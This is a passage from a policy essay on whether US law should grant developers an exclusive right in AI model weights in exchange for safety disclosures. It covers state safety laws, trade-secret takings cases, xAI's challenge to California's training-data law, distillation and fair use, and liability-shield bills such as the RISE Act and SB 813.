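These laws cover most of the duties that a conditional weights right would impose. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the three-day notice a conditional right might require. None of the laws makes developers deposit a sealed copy of the weights, but the main use of that copy would be to identify infringing models, which nobody needs to do without an exclusive right. A more serious gap is that the California and New York laws let developers choose many of their own tests, so a developer could comply with a framework that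 requires little. Legislators could close this gap without creating a property right by writing a minimum list of tests into the law.

The state fines are also small for companies of this size. The earlier calculation about losing a right works for fines too, with a fine F in place of the right's value. If c is again the cost of reporting an incident and p the chance of discovery, a developer who cares only about money will report when

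$$c < F\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the chance of discovery is 10%, a fine of $1 million makes reporting worthwhile only when reporting would cost less than about $111,000. The European maximum for a company with annual turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, which raises that threshold to about $33 million. A $300 million fine gives a developer as strong a reason to report as losing an exclusive right worth the same amount, and it works equally well on a developer that keeps its weights secret. These are maximum fines, and a regulator may settle for much less.

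Detecting violations matters as much as the size of the fine. An exclusive right gives the people a developer sues a reason to search its records for violations. Without that right, a public regulator loses their help. California tries to compensate by protecting whistleblowers, and the Illinois auditors should find some problems that nobody reported.

Having to publish information may also change what companies do, even where fines are small. Vermont passed a law in 2016 that made drug companies explain large price rises, and over the next four years the number of drugs with rises big enough to trigger the duty fell by 79%. An Oregon health-care coalition gave these figures to a federal appeals court, and PhRMA's *Appendix* (2026) reprints the court's opinion. The figures show only a correlation, and companies may have kept price rises just under the threshold. An AI developer could similarly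 avoid looking for incidents that it would have to report.

### Federal access before release

The US government has also obtained access to models before their release. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

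The government offered no exclusive rights in exchange for this access. It relied on its power to obstruct a release, and avoiding obstruction can be worth far more to a developer than five years of protection against copying. But the public has learned little from the arrangement, under which officials can learn a great deal about a model without customers or researchers learning anything. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

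### Whether the state must pay for trade secrets

Lee's warning about forced disclosure applies to any law that makes developers publish their trade secrets. Because the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property, the state could have to pay large compensation, or a court could block enforcement of the law.

Courts treat a regulation of this kind as a taking, without further inquiry, if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise they apply a test from *Penn Central v New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Musser notes that few courts have applied either test to trade secrets.

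The Supreme Court's only decision on the subject is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had submitted confidential data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and it objected to the agency's power to publish the data and use them when considering competitors' applications. The Court's conclusion depended on when the data were submitted. Until 1972 the statute did not address disclosure, and a company in a closely regulated industry could not assume that the agency would keep its data secret. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish health, safety and environmental data even if they were trade secrets. Companies that applied after that knew the terms, and the Court held that submitting data in exchange for the advantages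 of registration "can hardly be called a taking". The conditions only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and a company that would not accept them could still sell its pesticide abroad.

The Monsanto decision depended on what the government had promised, so the same data could be protected in one year and open to publication in another. Legislators can therefore reduce the risk of a takings claim by not promising secrecy. California and New York instead let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, which makes a takings claim against their present laws difficult. But if a state promised confidentiality and later published those secrets, developers could argue that they were in the same position as Monsanto in the years when the statute protected its data.

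*Monsanto* also depended on the company receiving a benefit from the government. Pesticide makers needed a registration before they could sell, but nobody in the United States formally needs a licence to release an AI model. If permission to sell counts as a benefit even where no licence exists, a state can attach disclosure duties to almost any product. If not, a state may have to offer something more in exchange for disclosure.

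In *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the formulas of their products. Musser describes the ruling as the only one to invalidate an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. One judge in the majority thought that publication would be a taking because it would wipe out the property completely. The other would have applied the rule on complete loss only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. The law also had no procedure for paying the companies.

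The case is a warning to legislators who want to publish how a developer trains a model. Those details are the nearest equivalent of a tobacco recipe, because a competitor can use them to make a similar product. A report of a safety incident would help a competitor much less. The decision also does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, and the disagreement within the majority makes it hard to apply elsewhere.

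*Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits the idea that permission to sell is a benefit. Federal rules required a family of raisin growers to give the government 47% of a crop in one year. The government defended the rules partly by comparing them with the exchange in *Monsanto*. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because growers do not owe the government part of their harvest for permission to sell the rest. But it distinguished the raisin rules from requirements that sellers of hazardous substances disclose health, safety and environmental information about them. That distinction helps the frontier safety laws, whose purpose is to reveal dangers, though a court would still have to accept that an AI model is hazardous in the relevant sense. It is less helpful for a law about copyright or consumer choice.

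### The Oregon drug-price case

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered an Oregon law on drug prices. The law applies to drugs that cost at least $100 a month and whose price has risen by at least 10% in a year. Manufacturers must report their costs and profits and explain the rise. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had published none of them by the time the court ruled.

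The court rejected the argument by PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. According to the opinion in PhRMA's appendix, the case was closer to *Monsanto* than to *Horne*, because companies have no constitutional right to enter a highly regulated market on their own terms. The federal government has regulated drugs since 1906, and Oregon had allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest for decades. The court added that companies have particularly weak grounds to expect health and safety information to stay secret. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed that the takings claim failed, but relied on Oregon's long-standing exception.

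AI developers can fairly answer that their industry has no regulatory history like that of drugs. A company that trained a model in 2022 had little reason to expect that a state would later ask for details. This argument is weaker for newer models, because the court also considered the law in force when the owner acquired its property. A developer that begins training after a disclosure law takes effect knows what it will have to disclose. A legislature that wants to avoid takings claims should therefore apply detailed duties only to future models. Little is lost by exempting existing models, because models have a short commercial life.

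PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review *PhRMA v O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, one question is whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. PhRMA (2026) overstates the Ninth Circuit's holding when it reads the court as saying that drug manufacturers can never bring takings claims over trade secrets. The court rejected a claim that every possible disclosure would be a taking, and said that a company's expectations vary with the secret and the public interest involved. A manufacturer could still sue over a particular disclosure.

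On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear drug companies' challenge to Oregon's disclosure law. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70–75% of cases in which it makes such a request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law, and argues that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and hides the costs to everyone else. Companies may pass the cost of compliance on to customers, so the public may pay something even for duties imposed without granting a monopoly, though likely far less for a short incident report than for a long explanation of business strategy.

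### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test for AI concerns a different California law, AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned or processed the data and why. The law applies to models released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

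Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the required summaries would take its property and compel it to speak, and that the law was too vague. It also supported PhRMA at the Supreme Court in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Other developers have complied. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries, and xAI has posted one too.

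On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue, but that its takings claim was too abstract because the company had not shown that a high-level summary would reveal any particular trade secret. The ruling settled very little about laws that require more detailed disclosure. A developer that identified a specific secret, explained its value and showed that the statute required publishing it would have a much better case.

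Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit heard argument in the appeal on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in the lower court, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still pursue its constitutional claims.

Free speech may be a bigger obstacle than property. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and whether a disclosure duty survives often depends on how strictly a court reviews it. Under the lenient test in *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance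 a substantial interest and be no broader than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, requires a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, and the Oregon law survived it too. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

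Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while a takings ruling would threaten them less. Safety frameworks may be more vulnerable to a speech challenge than training-data summaries. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made social media companies explain how they treated controversial kinds of content, because this could require them to reveal opinions. Requiring a developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable would be harder to defend than requiring audits and test results, because such an explanation looks more like an opinion, while the number of dangerous requests a model refused in a test is a fact.

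A conditional right would not remove this problem entirely. A developer could argue that the government cannot require people to give up constitutional rights in return for a benefit, and some scholars make a similar argument about trade secrets. But a developer that accepts the duties voluntarily has a weaker complaint than one that has no choice.

### What the state can order and what it may have to pay for

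Confidential reports to a regulator are the easiest disclosures to require. A trade secret survives when its owner gives it to an official who must keep it secret, so the developer loses much less than it would by publishing it. A state can collect detailed results on hacking and weapons tasks, first notices of incidents and the specifics of training in this way. Confidentiality also has a safety justification. Musser notes that even general information about how a developer collects its data can help an attacker plant harmful examples in the training data. The regulator has to protect what it receives, because a leak would harm the developer and possibly the public.

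States can probably also order developers to publish their main test results, accounts of past incidents and their safety procedures. Most of this would do little to help a competitor build the same model, and *Horne* leaves room for rules that require companies to disclose hazards. Musser suggests that courts might treat safety-testing disclosures as an extension of the state's wider powers in emergencies and public health, though they have not yet done so. The Supreme Court could narrow these powers if it hears PhRMA's case.

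Publication becomes legally risky when it would give competitors a usable recipe, such as a complete list of data sources with their proportions and filtering methods. A state can instead request the information confidentially, or publish it and provide compensation. Musser recommends a special procedure for compensation claims, because in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent such disputes to arbitration first. A developer would then receive the value of its lost secret without gaining the power to stop others from using its model.

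The case for compensation would be clearest if the law forced developers to publish the weights themselves, because that would end the trade secret and give competitors the finished product. A compulsory sealed deposit is harder to classify. The developer would keep its secret and its own copy, but it would have to hand over its most valuable file, and it could compare this to growers having to hand over raisins in *Horne*. Few safety duties require such a deposit, because a regulator can test a model through a secure connection.

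A conditional right would have a legal advantage for disclosures that a state cannot simply order. The right would give the developer a new benefit, so the exchange would resemble *Monsanto* even if the Supreme Court decided that permission to sell is not enough of a benefit. The government could probably also withdraw the right after a breach without paying compensation, since the Court held in 2018 that patents are public franchises that the executive can cancel in at least some circumstances.

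The remaining disclosures that such a right could secure are mostly detailed training methods and data lists. These have some safety value. For example, researchers could use a full list of sources to check whether a model had seen its test questions during training. But a regulator or an auditor could make the same check in confidence, and competitors who want to build a similar model would gain most from publication. That may justify encouraging disclosure as innovation policy. For safety, however, requiring a confidential report would usually burden the public less than granting an exclusive right.

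## The case against any exclusive right in weights

An exclusive right burdens the public even if its holder meets every safety duty. The holder can charge more for the model, and other people need permission to build on it. Legislatures usually accept these burdens because they expect the right to encourage investment that would not happen otherwise. Opponents of a right in weights reply that this investment is already happening without one.

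### Investment without a right

The usual economic argument for intellectual property is that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so companies will produce too little of it if competitors can copy it freely. Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer (2020), in *Intellectual Property Justification for Artificial Intelligence*, found no such market failure for AI tools. They argue that developers can keep rivals out in practice because they have data and expertise that others lack and sell services that need constant updating, which a mere copyist cannot provide. Outsiders also find it hard to see how a model works.

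Hilty is a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, which later applied similar reasoning to weights. In the institute's 2021 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law*, Drexl, Hilty and colleagues call weights "sufficiently protected" by trade secrets, contracts, unfair competition law and technical barriers. They also think the EU database right does not cover weights. Kop reviewed the components of an AI system in *AI & Intellectual Property* (2020) and concluded that "additional layers of rights do not seem advisable".

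These authors wrote before chatbots became a large business, and their main claim has held up well. Developers now spend enormous sums on frontier models, although no statute gives them an exclusive right in the weights. But opacity protects developers less than Hilty and colleagues supposed, because distillation lets a rival learn from a model without seeing inside it, and open-weight developers give up secrecy altogether. Kop also noticed that, under existing protection, doubts about patents push AI developers towards trade secrets and discourage disclosure. Hilty and colleagues expected the field's culture of sharing to make up for this. The leading American models are now closed, which suggests that Kop was right to worry.

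Supporters of a conditional right can fairly answer that they offer it in exchange for safety information, not as an incentive to train models. But with an ordinary patent, the public may get an invention that would not otherwise have existed, as well as a description of it. If developers would have trained the same models anyway, the disclosures alone have to justify everything the public gives up by granting the right.

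### Learning from a rival's product

Companies in most industries study their competitors' products and try to improve on them, and opponents of an exclusive right see distillation as the same practice. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They described distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

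The signatories were responding to possible US restrictions on open-weight models. Their letter does not discuss property in weights, but its reasoning is still relevant. Start-ups and universities can build on open weights without training a model from scratch, and customers who hold the weights depend less on a single supplier. Both advantages would shrink if developers who now publish weights freely began to charge for them. The signatories have their own interests in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and several others build products with them.

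Monash Lens compares distillation to reverse engineering, which copyright law has tolerated because copyright protects expression, not ideas or methods. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes distillation as learning from observed results and calls the accusation of theft nonsense.

Drexl and colleagues point to a related danger in EU trade-secret law, which may treat a model trained on misappropriated data as an infringing product and block its sale, even where selling it reveals none of the data. They expect this to hold back useful tools, and note that Japanese government guidelines rule out such treatment. A right that covered distilled models could similarly spread liability to every product built on one.

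Google and OpenAI signed the open letter within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In an Anthropic post on July 27, chief executive Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and that targeted measures should deal with distillation.

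Amodei disagrees with them about China and safety. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so in Amodei's view it lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier despite limits on chip exports. Sokhansanj would first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

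Amodei proposes tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He does not propose an exclusive right in weights, which would serve these aims poorly. An American property right would have little effect on a Chinese developer that trains and deploys its models at home. He would also require the safety tests without offering developers legal protection in return.

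### The fair-use inconsistency

AI developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, usually without permission, and have defended this as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected works. Opponents argue that developers who take this position cannot forbid others to train on their models' output.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, directs the same criticism at the US government. On September 1, 2026, the Department of Justice supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times and other publishers. It called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that requiring licenses for all training text would give an advantage to foreign adversaries that face no such requirement. About a week later, the National Security Agency and two other agencies warned about Chinese companies that distill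 American models. Klaassen objects that Washington calls training on copyrighted text fair use but calls distillation a "malicious attack".

Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks labs that did not ask permission to train should not dictate what customers do with the answers they receive. He wants smaller American labs to be free to distill frontier models through ordinary accounts, but not with stolen credentials.

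Developers can reply that their customers accept terms of use before receiving any answers, while most authors never made an agreement with an AI company. But the lack of an agreement hardly shows that the authors consented. Developers can also reply that fair use depends partly on whether the new use replaces the original in its market, and a distilled chatbot is a closer substitute for a chatbot than a chatbot is for a novel. This reply is weaker for news, because a reader who gets a summary from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper. A simpler difference between distillation and training on authors' work in US law is that a model's answers mostly have no human author and so no copyright. A distiller therefore usually doesn't need a fair-use defence.

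The inconsistency is therefore more about fairness than legal doctrine, and it is a serious objection to any right that covers distillation. Congress would give developers control over who learns from their models while the same developers asked the courts to deny authors similar control over their works. The government could defend the difference as a way to help American companies against Chinese ones, but a statute would also bind the American start-ups that Tan has in mind.

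The objection is much weaker against a right limited to the weight file and modified versions of it. A developer can consistently say that people may learn from material they obtained lawfully but may not take the file itself, as long as it accepts both rules for itself. Masnick cites against Anthropic its agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over a library of pirated books. A legislature could build this consistency into the scheme by requiring holders to let paying customers train on their models' answers. Closed developers would then lose the ability to forbid such training, which many of them value highly.

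### Compliance costs

Opponents also fear that a right with safety conditions would entrench the largest developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics, who say that safety scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture. The complaint combines several largely unrelated mechanisms that need different remedies.

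One is the fixed cost of compliance. Testing a model for help with cyberattacks costs roughly the same whether it has ten thousand users or ten million. Suppose the required tests and filings cost C for each model, and the right raises the model's revenue R by a fraction g. Registration is worth the money when

$$R > \frac{C}{g}$$

If the tests and filings cost $2 million and the right adds 5% to revenue, a developer recovers the cost only if its model earns more than $40 million. A developer below that level can opt out and pay nothing, but it then has no right of its own, and larger rivals can still sue it for infringing theirs.

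Existing safety laws widen this gap. A company that already tests its models and reports incidents under California or New York law would pay little extra to register. Those laws mostly don't apply to small developers, who would be paying for much of this work for the first time. The scheme would give the largest companies a new right for doing slightly more than the law already requires.

Critics of technology regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, as a law that strengthened large companies. Even a clear rise in market concentration after the GDPR would be an uncertain guide to the effects of a right in weights, because every business that handles personal data in the EU must comply with the GDPR, while a developer could choose not to register its weights. Websites might also have moved to bigger advertising suppliers because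 they looked legally safer, which is a separate effect from the suppliers' own compliance costs. AI customers may be just as cautious. If hospitals and banks come to treat registration as a mark of safety, small developers will have to register even if the right is worth nothing to them.

### Rivals who build on earlier models

The best evidence on how exclusive rights affect later research comes from genetics. A public project began sequencing the human genome in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, raced it and disclosed a draft in 2001. Celera protected its data by contract until the public project had resequenced the same genes, which it finished doing in 2003. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug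 companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although everyone knew the data would soon be free.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that Celera held in this way with the rest of the genome. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. About 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. The public project had given priority to medically promising genes, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after they became public, and compared those that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Across these methods, Celera's protection reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to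 30%.

The effect is large for a restriction that lasted two years at most. Publications on a gene rose in its first public year and then stayed at the higher level, so researchers were not simply holding back finished papers until the restriction ended. Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. Its entry may have sped up the public project, a benefit the study does not measure.

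Opponents of a right in weights can cite the Celera result, but it counts equally against the way developers protect models now. Celera had no statutory right in its data and relied on contracts and controlled access, as AI companies do. A legislature would have to decide whether an exclusive right would be better or worse than these protections.

Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found a much smaller effect for patents on human genes. They compared 4,858 patented genes with 10,666 that appeared only in unsuccessful patent applications. The two groups attracted similar amounts of research both before and after the applications. For publications and clinical trials, the estimates rule out an average change of more than about 2% in either direction. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to feature in a diagnostic test, compared with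 an average of 12%, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

A second comparison used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others and that applications reach them more or less at random. Its result was similar but less precise. Sampat and Williams also found signs, including how rare lawsuits were, that companies in this market managed to agree on licences.

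Sampat and Williams think disclosure may explain why Celera's contracts held back research when patents did not. Even unsuccessful applicants for gene patents had to publish the sequence in a form that anyone could use for further work, while Celera's users had to accept restrictions before they could see the data. Celera had also applied for patents, mostly without success, so Sampat and Williams warn that refusing patents may lead companies to choose something worse for the public.

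This evidence helps supporters of a conditional right more than its opponents, but only if the right leads to openness. An open-weight model under the right would resemble a patented gene, because anyone could study the weights and commercial users would need a licence. The developer of a registered closed model would publish only test results and a summary of its training, which are far less useful to someone who wants to build on the model. The right would help follow-on work when it led a company to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and hinder it when the company would otherwise have given the model away.

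Software may also behave differently from genes. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) studied patents that reached the US appeals court for patent cases. The court assigns judges at random, and whether a patent survives depends partly on which judges hear the case, so the study could separate the effect of losing a patent from the quality of the invention. When the court invalidated a patent, later citations to it rose by 50% on average. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from small firms building on inventions that large firms had patented.

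A start-up that fine-tunes a large company's model is in much the same position as those small firms. The 50% figure probably overstates the effect a right in weights would have, because companies rarely litigate a patent as far as an appeal unless it matters a great deal, and because a patent, unlike a right against copying, also binds independent inventors. A right against copying would still bind fine-tuners, since they start by copying the whole file.

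### Deciding what counts as adequate testing

A conditional right needs a minimum list of tests, and anyone who influences that list also influences who can obtain the right. The largest developers have the most experience in testing advanced models, so a regulator will ask their advice. Even acting in good faith, they can tilt the rules in their own favor by recommending the methods they already use and have paid for.

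Open and closed developers also have opposite interests in the design of the tests. Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. A closed developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Open models will tend to do worse on tests that give credit for such measures, while tests that measure only what the weights can do may make a closed model appear more dangerous than it is in practice. The open letter's signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suits open developers because nobody can demonstrate the harm from a rare catastrophe before it happens.

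The evidence for this kind of influence consists of incentives and public lobbying, and the genetics and patent studies do not help measure it. Some of the lobbying is evidence against it. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia, from all testing. The exemption would protect most small developers, but a start-up would lose it just as its models became good enough to compete with Anthropic's.

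A regulator with its own technical staff could write the tests and run them through a secure connection, which would also save small developers money. It could let developers use equivalent methods if they explain them. The design of the tests matters more if developers must pass them rather than only report their results, because a small change to a test can then change who gets a right.

### Small developers with weak security

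The practical barriers that Hilty and colleagues describe best protect the largest companies, which have the most data and can afford the best security. A ten-person company might lose its main asset through one employee's carelessness, and trade-secret law might not help if the company had neglected reasonable precautions. An exclusive right would bind even people who later downloaded a stolen copy, and would give the company something definite to show investors or license to a larger partner.

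The best reply to the charge of entrenchment depends on small companies being able to use the right. Kop describes the same problem with software patents, which can protect start-ups against bigger players but also expose them to "patent trolls", companies that acquire patents to demand payment. A start-up with a registered model would still need money to hire experts and sue a large company, and the large company could search the start-up's records for a missed filing that would suspend the right. A cheap tribunal with a fixed schedule of damages would help. So would public help with security, which would also make theft less likely, including theft by criminals who want a model for its dangerous abilities and will ignore an exclusive right.

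Small companies are also more likely to modify an existing model than to train a large one, because modification is much cheaper. A right in weights would help the small companies that train valuable models but raise costs for those that modify other people's. I think the second group is probably larger, so remedies for excluded rivals matter more than remedies for theft.

### Remedies

Each way of softening an exclusive right also makes it less valuable, and developers comply with the conditions of a right only if it is valuable enough to them. In the earlier calculation, the right had to be worth more than $270 million for a developer to gain more by reporting an incident than by hiding it. If licences and exemptions halved the value of a $400 million right to $200 million, the developer would do better to hide the incident. Fines could make up the difference, but a government that can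 impose large enough fines has less need of the right.

**Size thresholds.** Exempting small developers from the duties would remove most of the fixed cost, but it would also give them an exclusive right in return for nothing. Varying the duties with what the model can do makes more sense. A company registering a model that sorts photographs could file a short form, while one whose model can help with cyberattacks would have to run the full tests, whatever the company's size. A revenue threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could instead exclude the largest developers from the right, since they need it least, but those developers also hold much of the safety information the scheme is meant to obtain.

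Kop suggests protecting AI-made inventions for three to ten years, with compulsory licences. Drexl and colleagues consider the EU's 15 years too long for AI-generated databases because the field changes so fast. The Celera study found that two years of protection had lasting effects on research, which suggests that even the terms Kop proposes may be too long. A five-year right could cover the whole period when anyone would want to build on a model. A two-year right would be safer for follow-on work and would still cover the months when a new model earns the most.

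Celera allowed free academic use of its gene data, but research on those genes still suffered, likely in part because scientists could not pass the data on and needed Celera's permission for any commercial use of their discoveries. An exemption for weights should therefore let researchers share copies with one another and publish what they find. It should also cover companies that test a rival's model for safety, whatever their motives. Plant breeders may freely use protected varieties to develop new ones, but a similar freedom for fine-tuners would leave very little of the right, because a fine-tuned model normally contains most of the original.

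A compulsory licence lets anyone use protected material in return for a payment set by law or by an arbitrator. Drexl and colleagues call for research into such licences where AI works like a research tool, and point to a Swiss licence designed for biotechnology. They would also limit injunctions, which are court orders to stop, where protected AI inputs such as training data are indispensable to later innovators. If these rules applied to weights, Oxbow could not stop Quay, the hosting company in the earlier example, from selling its modified version of Tern, but Quay would have to pay Oxbow a share of the revenue.

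Compulsory licences most directly address the loss measured by Williams and by Galasso and Schankerman, because a small company would no longer need a large one's consent. They are simple enough for open-weight models, whose files are already public. For a closed model, permission is useless without the file, and forcing a developer to hand over a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The law should limit compulsory licences to weights that developers have published, and require licensees to keep the safeguards and report incidents themselves. Someone would still have to set a price, which is difficult for a product that may be obsolete within two years.

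Williams mentions that the government could reward a company without excluding anyone by buying out its right. A public body could have paid Celera a lump sum and put its genes in the public domain. If a model is safe to release, a government could similarly pay the developer to publish the weights under a free licence.

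## The case for offering developers immunity instead of property

Buying out a right costs public money. A government can also reward openness and safety work by relieving developers of an existing legal burden, such as lawsuits over harm, copyright claims, antitrust law or regulatory paperwork. A safe harbour is a rule that gives this relief to developers who meet stated conditions. It does not let anyone stop others from copying a model, so start-ups can keep building on existing weights.

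Current law can penalise openness, a problem that immunity of this kind addresses and an exclusive right does not. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that a developer that publishes safety evaluations or internal records creates a "paper trail" for anyone suing it for negligence. A developer that releases powerful weights "as is" may be harder to sue, because it has given up control over how others use them. Nobel et al. would like the law to penalise reckless releases and protect the disclosures that let outsiders audit a model.

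### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), it was the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. When licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use an AI product to serve a client, the shield prevents the client from suing the developer over the product's errors.

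In return, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make the developer publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The card describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text it receives before a user's question and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, a stricter rule than California's or New York's, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

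The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people can still sue for fraud. A developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a significant new failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after that date. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product confuses two drugs, and does nothing. A patient harmed on 20 March would have to show recklessness, because the deadline is 31 March. A patient harmed on 10 April can rely on the missed deadline, but has to prove that an update would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the doctor never read the documents.

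The disclosure duties are also less strict than they look. A model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which is a low standard if the peers publish little. The bill sets no minimum list of tests and would not require developers to report incidents to a regulator.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity", since professionals remain responsible for their advice. That is true, but doctors and their insurers would then pay for some errors that the developer was better placed to prevent. A patient whose doctor used the product with reasonable care might recover no damages from anyone.

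PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee, although the bill was written to take effect on December 1, 2025. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a much broader immunity and dropped it. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the state attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers would have had to demonstrate "heightened care" to these organisations and disclose risks and incidents to them. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have applied only if the product was certified at the time of the injury, and the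 certifier could have withdrawn certification from a product that no longer met its requirements.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because independent specialists could revise safety standards faster than a government agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was much more critical. It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but deploys its cars anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Neither the company nor the software's developer would have been liable. Companies using certified products would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might make later harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers would have been tempted to relax their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, considered itself one of only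 a handful of organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, said the shield was also unnecessary. A developer that follows good safety standards can already tell a court so, and the court can decide whether the standards were adequate.

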